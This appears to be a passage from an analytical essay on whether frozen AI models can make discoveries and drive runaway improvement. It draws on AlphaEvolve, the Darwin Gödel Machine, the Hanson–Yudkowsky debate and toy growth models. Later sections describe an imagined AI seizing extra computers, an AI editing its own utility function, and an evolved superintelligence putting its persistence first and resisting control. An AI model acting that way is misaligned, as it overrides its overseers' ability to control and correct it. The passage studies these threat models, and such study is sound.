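How the gap changes over time would matter more than its size. Suppose that in the first month, the frozen systems with notes solve 60% of the new problems and the updating systems with notes solve 63%. If the figures in the sixth month are 80% and 83%, the frozen systems have kept learning, and changing the weights brings a small, steady advantage. If they are 62% and 85%, the frozen systems have almost stopped improving while the updating ones have kept improving, as Byrnes would predict.

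Even that result would have two possible causes. The frozen systems might have kept bad notes, or their weights might be unable to use the new ideas however well someone explained them. To find out which, the experimenters could ask a human expert in the new language to write the best notes that would fit in the context, then give them to a frozen copy. If the copy caught up, better note-taking would be enough. If it still failed while the updating systems succeeded, the frozen weights would be the likely obstacle.

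## Whether discovery needs variation and selection

A model that learns an unfamiliar game finds out something the game's designers already knew. Campbell argued that genuine gains in knowledge require blind trials and a test, and his argument applies most directly to finding out what nobody yet knows. Since 2023 researchers have built systems that make discoveries by evolving computer programs. In 2026 language models began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics by working on them at length, without an evolving population.

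### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. In both, a language model proposes changes to a program and an evaluator runs the changed program and scores it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, applied the newer system to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Novikov and colleagues wrote a simple program that searches for cheaper methods, and had AlphaEvolve improve that program. One cycle goes as follows:

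1. The harness draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and a description of the task.
3. The language model writes a change to the parent, such as adding random noise so that the search explores more widely.
4. The harness applies the change, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child from several random starting points and records the fewest multiplications it reaches, and how often it reaches them.
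6. The database stores the child with its score, so that later cycles can use it as a parent.

The database in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) favours high-scoring programs but also keeps a variety, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes useful later. The improved search program found a way to multiply matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The paper reports that the improvements took 15 mutations.

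This loop meets Maynard Smith's conditions for evolution. A child program can have children of its own, it keeps most of its parent's code, and the changes differ from one child to the next. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the loop as one that "mimics natural selection". But the variation is far from blind, because the model encodes a great deal of knowledge about programming and mathematics. One system can also combine a model whose weights stay fixed throughout, an evolving population of programs, and ordinary learning, since each search program uses gradient descent to adjust the numbers in a candidate method.

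Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. A program AlphaEvolve wrote to schedule work in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

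FunSearch used millions of samples from a small language model to evolve a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve evolves hundreds of lines with only thousands of samples. Larger models did not help FunSearch, but AlphaEvolve does better as its model improves. This suggests that a search can need hundreds or thousands of times fewer samples when its proposals are more informed. However, AlphaEvolve's prompts also contain much more information, so the reduction is not due to the model alone.

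### Removing parts of the search

AlphaEvolve's designers ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Results got worse without the evolving population, without the detailed prompts or with a weaker model. But a fair test of evolution also has to compare it with a simpler method on the same budget.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran such a test in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. AlphaEvolve is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared it with two simpler methods. In repeated sampling, a model writes many separate programs and they keep the best. In the other method, they show the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without crashing, and it writes new ones. This method has inheritance but almost no selection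 until the end, when they again keep the best program. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

| | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Random parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
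| Problems on which it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | 7 of 9 | – | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

So choosing parents by their scores brought little or no advantage here. But Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one run of ShinkaEvolve per problem, so luck may have affected the comparison. AlphaEvolve is still far ahead on the spheres, but it probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so we cannot tell how much of its lead comes from evolution.

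In ten machine-learning contests, repeated sampling matched or beat AIDE, a purpose-built evolutionary system, in only two. Sampling that built new programs from randomly chosen earlier ones did so in six. Building on earlier programs evidently helped in these contests, even when they weren't chosen by score. Evolution involves both inheritance and selection, so an experiment that removes both at once cannot separate their effects.

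Other comparisons favour evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a search for programs that manage a mobile phone network. Every method had the same model, evaluator, task description and limit of 64 proposals, and ran ten times. Evolution kept improving as it made more proposals, whereas prompting alone gained little after the first few.

The results may conflict partly because researchers usually test only one budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying the number of separate starts and the number of rounds after each start. The ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with forty. Claims that evolution wins or loses therefore mean little without a specified budget and task.

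Human knowledge also affects these results a great deal, and in the following cases people did part of the discovering before selection began. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes the best known total and several expert hints. It reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to widen the search, and every method they tried reached 0.3482. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

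### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves the harness around a model. It is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's hypothetical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

The system starts with one agent, which is powered by a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and can run commands and edit files. In every round, the system chooses a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent studies the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

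After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvement on SWE-bench carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0% of the tasks with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. Some of the evolved features use repeated sampling, an already known method in which the agent makes several attempts at a task and a model picks the best. Part of the gain therefore probably came from using more computation on each task.

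Zhang and colleagues also ran two ablations. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon levelled off, so the improved agents were apparently better at improving agents. When the system always modified its latest version instead of choosing from an archive, one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, the best agent had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

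The second ablation removed the archive and the preference for high scores together, so it can't separate their effects. A better comparison would keep only the best agent so far and modify that one. Another would ask the original agent for 80 separate redesigns.

Selection also depends on a reliable test. Gideoni and colleagues found that automated searches for better harnesses often picked a lucky candidate, because each was tested on only about a hundred mathematics questions. The winners' scores fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did better than these searches until the researchers retested the most promising candidates more carefully.

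Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have changed how the search chooses parents and what it can modify. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. This is learning or self-improvement, since a single agent changes and nothing multiplies, although the survey calls it evolving. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a system from the same year that makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too.

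### Erdős problems without a population

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the many hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 difficult and interesting conjectures from them that were open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked five language models to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Each agent had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It could check drafts, keep notes and hand parts of the work to copies of itself, but no program ran an evolutionary search over proofs.

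Four of the models solved nothing, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. One of the two is about how many primes divide the sums of pairs of numbers from a set of whole numbers. For the set {1, 2, 3}, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the set, and Erdős asked whether it always grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as the square root of the size. When a set grows from 100 numbers to 10,000, the logarithm doubles, while the square root becomes ten times as large.

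Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved this problem in all four of its attempts, and Bloom thinks the four proofs contain three distinct arguments. It also solved three more of the 68 conjectures, one in two out of four attempts and the other two in one out of three attempts each. But all 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures failed. Epoch AI, the research organisation that ran the test, reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that all the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

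These results show that a machine can make a discovery worth publishing without an evolving population. We can't tell from them whether an evolutionary system would have done worse, because Adamczewski and Bloom did not give one the same conjectures. Gideoni and colleagues cite work by Tsoukalas and others, who found that a very simple evolutionary system could compete with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, so the elaborate parts of AlphaEvolve seem to add little here too.

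Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them through the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. We can learn little from published successes about how many trials a discovery takes. When OpenAI announced ten earlier mathematical results, it acknowledged failing on other major problems but did not say how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*.

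### Generate and test

Many independent attempts followed by a check are usually called "generate and test". Whether this counts as evolution depends on what the attempts pass on to one another:

| Method | Do later candidates inherit from earlier ones? | Do better candidates have more offspring? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a checker | No | No, the checker only picks the winner |
| Backtracking in one chain of reasoning | Yes, new steps build on the steps kept so far | Only in that the reasoner abandons dead ends |
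| Sampling with random parents | Yes | Hardly, since any program that runs can be a parent |
| AlphaEvolve, Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes |

Generating independent attempts and checking each one amounts to one round of selection, but it is not a Darwinian process, because the attempts have no offspring. Twenty proofs by the same model resemble one another because the same weights produced them, and a good proof has no effect on the next one.

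Backtracking is closer to evolution. Suppose a model proves a useful lemma, gets stuck trying to finish the proof with algebra, and returns to the lemma to try geometry. Both continuations inherit the lemma. If the model kept dozens of unfinished proofs and extended the promising ones more often, it would be running a Darwinian process. But in an ordinary chain of reasoning, backtracking is best described as generate and test with a memory, because the model follows one line at a time and can use the reason for one failure to decide what to try next. Natural selection cannot use failures this way in Valiant's model.

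Memory can provide much of the advantage people attribute to evolution. Cziko's thief may need 10,000 attempts to guess a four-digit code. If the cash machine confirmed each digit separately, he would need at most 40, because he could keep the correct digits and work on the rest. He would not need a population of codes. Similarly, an agent working in Lean can keep a proven lemma while it looks for the rest of the proof. A population becomes more useful when the best route passes through candidates that look worse, as with the two low-scoring ancestors in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

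### What this means for Campbell's claim

Campbell was right that discovery needs a test, at least for these systems. AlphaEvolve relies on its evaluator to reject the model's bad suggestions. In the official Erdős run, 66 of Astra's 68 attempts ended without a result that counted, and no money would have been spent on those 66 if the model could have predicted which of its ideas would work. Testing an idea can even take more work than producing it. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, the proof took 18 pages, but a later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to derive an established result that Lean's library lacked.

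Campbell's emphasis on blindness is harder to defend. If the thief learned that the code began with 19, he would have 100 codes to try instead of 10,000, though he would still need the cash machine to test them. Language models have this kind of partial foresight. Random symbols would practically never form a valid proof of an open conjecture, while Astra solved two of its problems in every attempt. Campbell could trace this foresight to the trials of the mathematicians whose work the model was trained on, but then blind trials would explain little of the discovery itself.

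The stronger claim, that discovery needs a Darwinian process, has little support. Gideoni and colleagues often got equally good results with almost no selection among parents, and Astra's proofs needed no population. Evolution looks like one useful way to organise a search, especially when a task has a graded score and allows many small improvements.

A fair test of the strong claim would use problems that need many successive improvements, such as arranging spheres. It would compare an evolving population, sampling with random parents, independent attempts and one long chain of reasoning, all with the same model, evaluator, background knowledge and budget. Following Oved and colleagues, it would repeat the comparison at many budgets. If the evolving population had no advantage at any budget, that would be strong evidence against the view that discovery must be Darwinian. If its lead over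 sampling with random parents grew with the budget and persisted with better models, critics would have to accept that selection contributes something that inheritance and knowledge do not.

Testing Campbell's own claim requires different evidence. Epoch AI has published full records of some attempts, including the model's reasoning, so researchers could count the approaches that Astra tried and abandoned before each success. A large number would count against Gabora's view that creative people work with a few well-chosen possibilities, if that view extends to machines. If models regularly went straight to the answer on problems that had been open for decades, that would count against Campbell. A defender of Campbell could still say that the trials took place unseen in the network's activations, but would then need to provide evidence of them there.

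## Whether fixed systems can still produce runaway improvement

Research into artificial intelligence is a kind of discovery. If machines could do it well, they might build better machines, which would do it better still. The oldest well-known version of this argument does not involve a machine that changes itself, so freezing a system would not necessarily remove the danger of runaway improvement. People who fear that danger often picture a single program rewriting its own mind, which a frozen system cannot do.

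### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good described runaway improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

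Good's machine designs better machines without changing itself, so his argument works just as well if every machine in the series stays fixed. The argument is weakest where he says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the first machine might design a slightly better one, and the next improvement might be far harder.

### Closing the loop

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a more dramatic version of runaway improvement in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected an AI at some point to go "FOOM", meaning it would become far more capable than anything else around within weeks or hours. He later added that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

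Yudkowsky pointed out that so far in history, the processes that produce improvements have hardly changed. He called such an unchanging layer a protected level. Natural selection produced cats and people, but species almost never alter how natural selection works, and sex is one of the few exceptions. People then produced science and technology with brains much like those of the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no protected level, because it could improve the system that makes the improvements.

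He compared the difference to two ways of using a bond. Suppose a bond of $100 pays 10% a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $300 over 30 years, and her income grows in a straight line, *y* = *m* · *t*. If she buys more bonds with the interest, her income depends on what she has already earned:

d*y*/d*t* = *m* · *y*

The solution is exponential growth. With interest added yearly, she gains about $1,645 in the same 30 years. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict the course of a self-improving AI from such an equation. He used it to explain why he did not expect the future to continue past trends.

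Yudkowsky's example of a self-improvement loop is an AI that stores its memories by some method X. If programmers ask it for a better method, it can solve the problem like any other and then install the answer in itself. But such a loop does not guarantee runaway improvement. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code once, gain perhaps 50% in speed and never improve again. EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules of thumb, improved a few of them and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky compared the two outcomes to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies down if each neutron leads to an average of 0.9994 further neutrons and keeps growing if it leads to 1.0006. He thought a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or accelerate, because steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly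 the right strength.

### Rewriting, learning and succession

A system could take part in runaway improvement by rewriting itself while it runs, learning without limit, or designing a successor, and freezing the system affects each of these differently.

Freezing a model's weights stops it from rewriting them and limits its learning, but it can still gather notes and tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its programming scores by changing only the harness around a frozen model. Such gains stop once better notes and tools no longer help the same weights. A frozen model can also get more done on more hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would have needed 50 years to carry out its planned improvements on a thousand processors, but then rented or seized many more computers. Copies of a frozen model could use the extra computers too.

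Freezing a model's weights does not prevent it from building a successor. It can study training methods, write the code for a better model and test it, and all the improvements go into the new model's weights.

The difference between rewriting and succession is partly a matter of when the change takes effect. A program that overwrites its weights and keeps running has rewritten itself, but if it saves the new weights to a file and someone starts that file the next morning, it has a successor. In Yudkowsky's terms, each running model has a protected level but the line of models does not, because what one generation discovers determines how the next one thinks. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to begin when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a leading textbook on it, which a frozen model could do.

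Freezing might still slow improvement. A self-rewriting program could install a better memory method at once, while a company that has to train a new model may wait months for the benefit.

### Improvement without a self-improver

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI is more likely to speed up its own progress through the automation of AI research than through an agent that modifies itself. He objected that writers on the subject usually imagine advanced AI as a single rational mind with goals. He proposed looking instead at how AI systems are produced, through research and development, and at what they do, which is perform tasks for people. AI research also consists of tasks, which developers can automate one by one.

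Suppose a laboratory has one system that suggests network designs, another that writes training code, a third that cleans data and a fourth that looks for faults in the results. None of them is trying to become more intelligent. If the laboratory uses what they produce to build better versions of all four, the next round goes faster. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described this as a technology base advancing "at AI speed", and contrasted it with an agent striving to be more capable. A later summary, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, goes further and claims that self-transforming agents have "no natural role" in recursive improvement, though it still counts strongly self-modifying agents as a concern because somebody might build one anyway.

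Current practice fits Drexler's description fairly well. Companies train a model, freeze it, use it in research and then train another. But his argument shows only that improvement can lead to further improvement without a self-modifying agent, not that this feedback will be strong.

Hanson had used a similar scenario to argue for doubt. He imagined a company called UberTool that makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the best ones to itself until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed using computers this way in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights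 from a large community as well as a few big ones. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have substantially changed the rate of economic growth.

### A toy model

A small calculation can separate the existence of feedback from its strength. Suppose researchers need 12 months to produce the first generation of a model. Each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast as before, because the researchers use it in their work. The next improvement is always harder, and takes 1.2 times as much effort as the one before. The second generation then takes 12 × 1.2 / 1.5, or 9.6 months, and every later interval is 0.8 times the previous one. The total for all the generations, however many there are, is

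12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

The first ten generations arrive within about 54 months, and all later generations would have to arrive in the six months after that. This is runaway improvement, since each gain makes the next come sooner, even though every model in the series is frozen and contributes only research.

If each generation instead makes research 1.2 times as fast and the next needs 1.5 times the effort, each interval is 1.25 times as long as the last, and the first ten generations take about 33 years. Progress slows down even though each model still helps to build the next.

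No real process could fit endless generations into 60 months, so the simple version must fail somewhere. It could fail because some work, such as a training run or a safety test, is hard to speed up, or because the difficulty doesn't grow at a constant rate. The table gives the length of each interval in months. The fourth column assumes that the effort factor starts at 1.2 and rises by 0.1 each time. The last column assumes that three months of every interval can never get shorter.

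| Generation | Speed 1.5, effort 1.2 | Speed 1.2, effort 1.5 | Speed 1.5, effort rising from 1.2 | Speed 1.5, effort 1.2, three months fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 7.7 | 18.8 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 29.3 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 36.6 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| 7 | 3.1 | 45.8 | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 57.2 | 11.3 | 4.9 |

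When the effort factor rises, progress speeds up for several generations and then slows. Someone watching generations 2 to 4 could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion. If three months of each interval are fixed, the intervals settle towards three months and the 60-month limit disappears. A new generation every three months would still be alarming if each were as large an advance as the last. Both cases count against Yudkowsky's claim that improvement must either die out or explode. He is right about the simplest model, where the outcome depends only on which factor is larger, but the factors need not stay constant.

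### How quickly improvements get harder

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about the effort factor. Yudkowsky thought human evolution gave no sign that better minds get much harder to find. Selection pressure was roughly constant, and getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He also thought a designer could get well past our level just by correcting the many visible flaws in human thinking.

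Hanson answered that noticing a flaw is much easier than building something without it. A person can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. He compared minds to cities, arguing that New York works well because of a vast number of interdependent details, and that no brilliant theory would let anyone design a far better city from scratch. He also complained that Yudkowsky had picked out two factors that speed each other up and ignored dozens of others. In Hanson's experience of growth economics, such feedback loops usually produce ordinary exponential growth.

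The argument from evolution is suggestive at best. Natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence, so the difficulty of evolving a better brain is little evidence of how hard it is for a laboratory to find a better training method. Hanson's city is also only an analogy, and language models have improved a good deal through general design changes, such as the transformer, that did not require anyone to understand every detail of a trained network.

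Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to grow. Hanson estimated that it would need more than 20 orders of magnitude of growth, or over 60 doublings, to go from being unimportant to taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought two to six orders of magnitude would take it from the critical point to advanced nanotechnology, after which growth would be easier. Runaway improvement in the toy model does not depend on either figure, because a chain can accelerate for a while and stop well short of both.

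### The bootstrap fallacy

Some researchers have doubted that a machine could keep improving itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that many in the field called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy", because every learning program of the previous half-century had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Other arguments for doubt are that chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it, and that a system that learns quickly has to start with strong assumptions, which limit what it can learn.

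Hall does not accept the conclusion. He asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a learner can improve without limit. His best example is the scientific community. Individual scientists have poor memories, get stuck in their assumptions and die, but the community as a whole shows no upper bound on what it can learn. When one person's assumptions are wrong, somebody else can try different ones. Hall reasons that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines.

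The community Hall describes could consist of frozen systems, since his argument doesn't require each member to keep changing. Science has always advanced partly through new people, and new generations of models could play the same role. But a thousand copies of one model are a poor substitute for a thousand scientists. Hall's community works because its members make different mistakes, and copies with the same weights are likely to share the same blind spots.

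Hall expected any takeoff to be fairly slow, because he thought the feedback could not become unlimited until many AIs had reached the level of research scientists. He also predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That second prediction has held up poorly, since programming, the skill that AI research needs, was one of the first skilled jobs that language models did well.

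*AI self-improvement is possible* answers a related objection, that people and institutions try to improve themselves but never become ultra-intelligent, so the returns must diminish. The essay notes that children learn to walk more slowly than most young animals but end up far more capable, and infers that they use their early abilities to build better ones. It estimates that a machine might do the same in between five minutes and a day. A commenter offered a simpler explanation for children's slow start, that human babies are born with unfinished brains because a larger head would make birth too dangerous. Even if the essay is right about children, their development levels off in adulthood, so their example cannot show that a machine's development would continue.

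### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence stresses the learning of new skills, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is implausible. He thought intelligence always suits a particular body and environment, so a better brain alone would not make its owner vastly more capable. He also thought most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. As a further argument, he pointed to science, which improves its own instruments and methods but seems to advance at a steady rate, even though the number of researchers has grown enormously.

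This objection is strong against a program that improves itself in isolation. It is weaker against succession in a laboratory, where the models have access to code, computers, earlier results and human researchers. Drexler's account resembles Chollet's, because it places the improvement in a whole technology rather than inside one mind. Only the part of the objection based on evidence from science still applies. If each advance needs far more work than the last, the effort factor in the toy model is high and may cancel the extra speed.

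### Deutsch on universality and stasis

David Deutsch denies that machines could ever surpass people in the kind of thinking they can do. He regards all thinking as computation, and concludes from the universality of computers that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, given enough time and memory. Hall ends by hoping that much the same is true.

However, universality does not limit speed, and the toy model requires only speed. Hall calculated that a program with human-level ability, running a thousand times faster than a person, could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. People might eventually understand all of it and still be unable to keep up. Deutsch replies that the same technology will speed up human thought. That may be true in the long run, but a company can move a model to faster chips in a day, and nobody knows how to move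 a brain to faster hardware.

Deutsch's history of early humans is a better reason for doubt. He thinks our ancestors could create new explanations long before modern humans appeared, because they were already learning complex skills by imitation. If they had used this ability to innovate, each innovation would have made more possible, and progress would have been exponential. Instead, they made almost no progress for hundreds of thousands of years. Deutsch blames cultures that survived by being copied faithfully and that trained children to fear anything new.

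Hall reads similar evidence differently. Neanderthal technology barely changed for 100,000 years, so he suspects that Neanderthals lacked the general learning ability of modern humans. Archaeologists cannot easily distinguish a mind that is unable to innovate from one whose culture forbids it. If Deutsch is right, though, general intelligence alone is not enough for runaway improvement, since a population that has it can exist for a very long time without any.

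AI companies differ from the cultures he describes because they pay for novelty and can measure some kinds of progress. But a milder form of the problem could arise if each generation of models learned mainly from the previous generation's text and judgments. Each generation might then inherit the same assumptions and avoid the strange ideas that would correct them.

### A theorem about machines that build machines

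In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, Samuel Alexander (2020) proved a result that at first seems to rule out an endless chain of improvement. He considered idealised machines that believe nothing false and know every logical consequence of what they know, and he ranked them by a kind of mathematical knowledge.

The ranking starts with a program that stops without printing anything, which has rank 0. A program that prints that program has rank 1, and a program that prints the rank 1 program has rank 2. Another program prints all of these one after another, forever. Its rank must be higher than every whole number, so it gets the first infinite rank, written ω. Higher ranks follow, such as ω + 1 for a program that prints the ω program. A machine's score is the smallest rank above those of all the programs it knows to belong to this family.

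Now suppose machine X builds machine Y, and X knows both Y's code and that Y believes only truths. The proof runs as follows:

1. From Y's code, X can write a program *P* that prints every program Y would ever name as a member of the family.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything *P* prints belongs to the family.
3. By definition, *P* then belongs to the family as well, and its rank is above everything on Y's list.
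4. X knows this, so X's score is higher than *P*'s rank, which equals Y's score.

So the parent always ranks higher than the child. These ranks can't go down forever, just as nobody can count down forever from a whole number, so there can be no endless chain of such machines in which each builds the next alone. Alexander compares this to an old biological principle, which Darwin supported, that no organism fertilises itself for an unlimited number of generations.

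The theorem is valid, but it does little to address the fear of runaway improvement. The score measures one kind of mathematical knowledge, and Alexander says the child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems. The chain can also be very long, because a score of ω can drop to a billion in one step and then take a billion more steps to reach zero.

The proof also relies on strong assumptions. Under them, a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a machine that knows its own code cannot know that even an exact copy of itself is truthful. Language models produce many false statements, and no developer can prove that a trained network is truthful. Alexander also points out that the proof fails if two machines each write part of the child and keep their parts secret from each other, because neither knows the whole code. Real models also learn from people, experiments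 and the world, so no model builds its successor from its own knowledge alone.

### Measurements of AI-driven research

None of these objections settles how strong the feedback is, which has to be measured. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its models carry out. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic rated its own research using its own models, so the figure deserves some caution.

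In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. Cunningham and colleagues found that same month that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

AI can do a quarter of the work without doubling the pace. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 26 days' worth of it instantly. The other 74 days remain, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to remove half the time, and even removing 90% would make the project only ten times as fast. The comparison is rough, because a share of work is not the same as a share of time, and AI may also help with the work that people lead.

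The missing doubling is not strong evidence against a future runaway either. In the toy model, a speed-up of 1.5 times per generation is enough for a runaway if the next generation needs only 1.2 times the effort. Because the outcome depends on the relation between these two factors, the finding by Cunningham and colleagues is more relevant than either of Anthropic's. However, it describes the feedback in 2026, and the factors could change with a better model or a harder problem. Researchers would need to measure both over several successive generations to see how they are changing. They could give one team the newest model and a similar team the previous one, time them on the same research, and record how much work each further improvement of equal size requires. They would also have to separate AI's contribution from the effects of larger budgets and more computers.

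### The premise about cognition

The fear of runaway improvement depends on a modest premise about cognition, which is that machines can do most of the intellectual work of designing better machines. I. J. Good stated it in 1965. The premise does not depend on whether ideas copy themselves or compete in the head, and it does not require a mind to change while it is in use. Building a fixed general intelligence would therefore not rule out an explosion, nor would proof that thinking is Darwinian show that one is likely.

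The theories of mind matter indirectly, because they affect how fast AI research can go. If Campbell is right that new knowledge always requires blind trials, AI research will keep needing experiments, including large training runs, which are slow and expensive. If Byrnes is right that a mind must change its weights to build one new idea on another, a frozen model will get stuck in the middle of long research projects, and each generation will speed up research less than it otherwise would. Its successor could still train on whatever it had found out, so learning would continue in steps from one model to the next, even with each model's weights fixed.

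Runaway improvement also requires a second premise, about research rather than minds. Each generation must speed up research by more than the next improvement adds to the work required, and this must continue for long enough to matter. Present measurements suggest that this condition does not yet hold.

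## Whether a mind that does not evolve is easier to control

Even a machine that improved slowly or not at all could be dangerous if it had aims its makers did not intend and resisted their attempts to switch it off. Evolution gave animals a fear of death and often a desire for dominance, so some people hope that a designed mind would lack such drives. A second, independent hope is that a mind that never changes would be easier to supervise, because it would stay as it was when people tested it.

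### A puzzle solver that edits its own goal

Telmo Menezes (2016) defends an extreme version of the first hope in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. The paper defines intelligence as the ability to maximise a utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes. The designer of a chess program writes this rule. Nobody writes one for evolved creatures, but they behave roughly as if persistence were the goal, because only lineages that persist are still around.

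His example is a program that solves a sliding-block puzzle, with eight numbered blocks and one gap in a 3 × 3 grid. After *n* steps its utility is

100 − *n* if the blocks are in order, and −*n* if they are not.

The shortest solution from Menezes's starting position takes two steps, so the best possible score is 98. But if the program can also edit its utility function, it can set its utility to infinity wherever the blocks are. No solution can beat that, so the program makes the edit and stops moving blocks.

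Menezes thinks every designed superintelligence would eventually become inert in this way. Its designers could try to protect the utility function, but a superintelligence could by definition find a way around the protection that no person would think of. An evolved superintelligence would keep going, because evolution removes whatever fails to persist. Menezes concludes that it would put its own persistence first and that people could not control it. He also claims that better protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous, because it would spend longer pursuing its original goal and might start an evolutionary process of its own in that time.

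### Whose goals judge the edit

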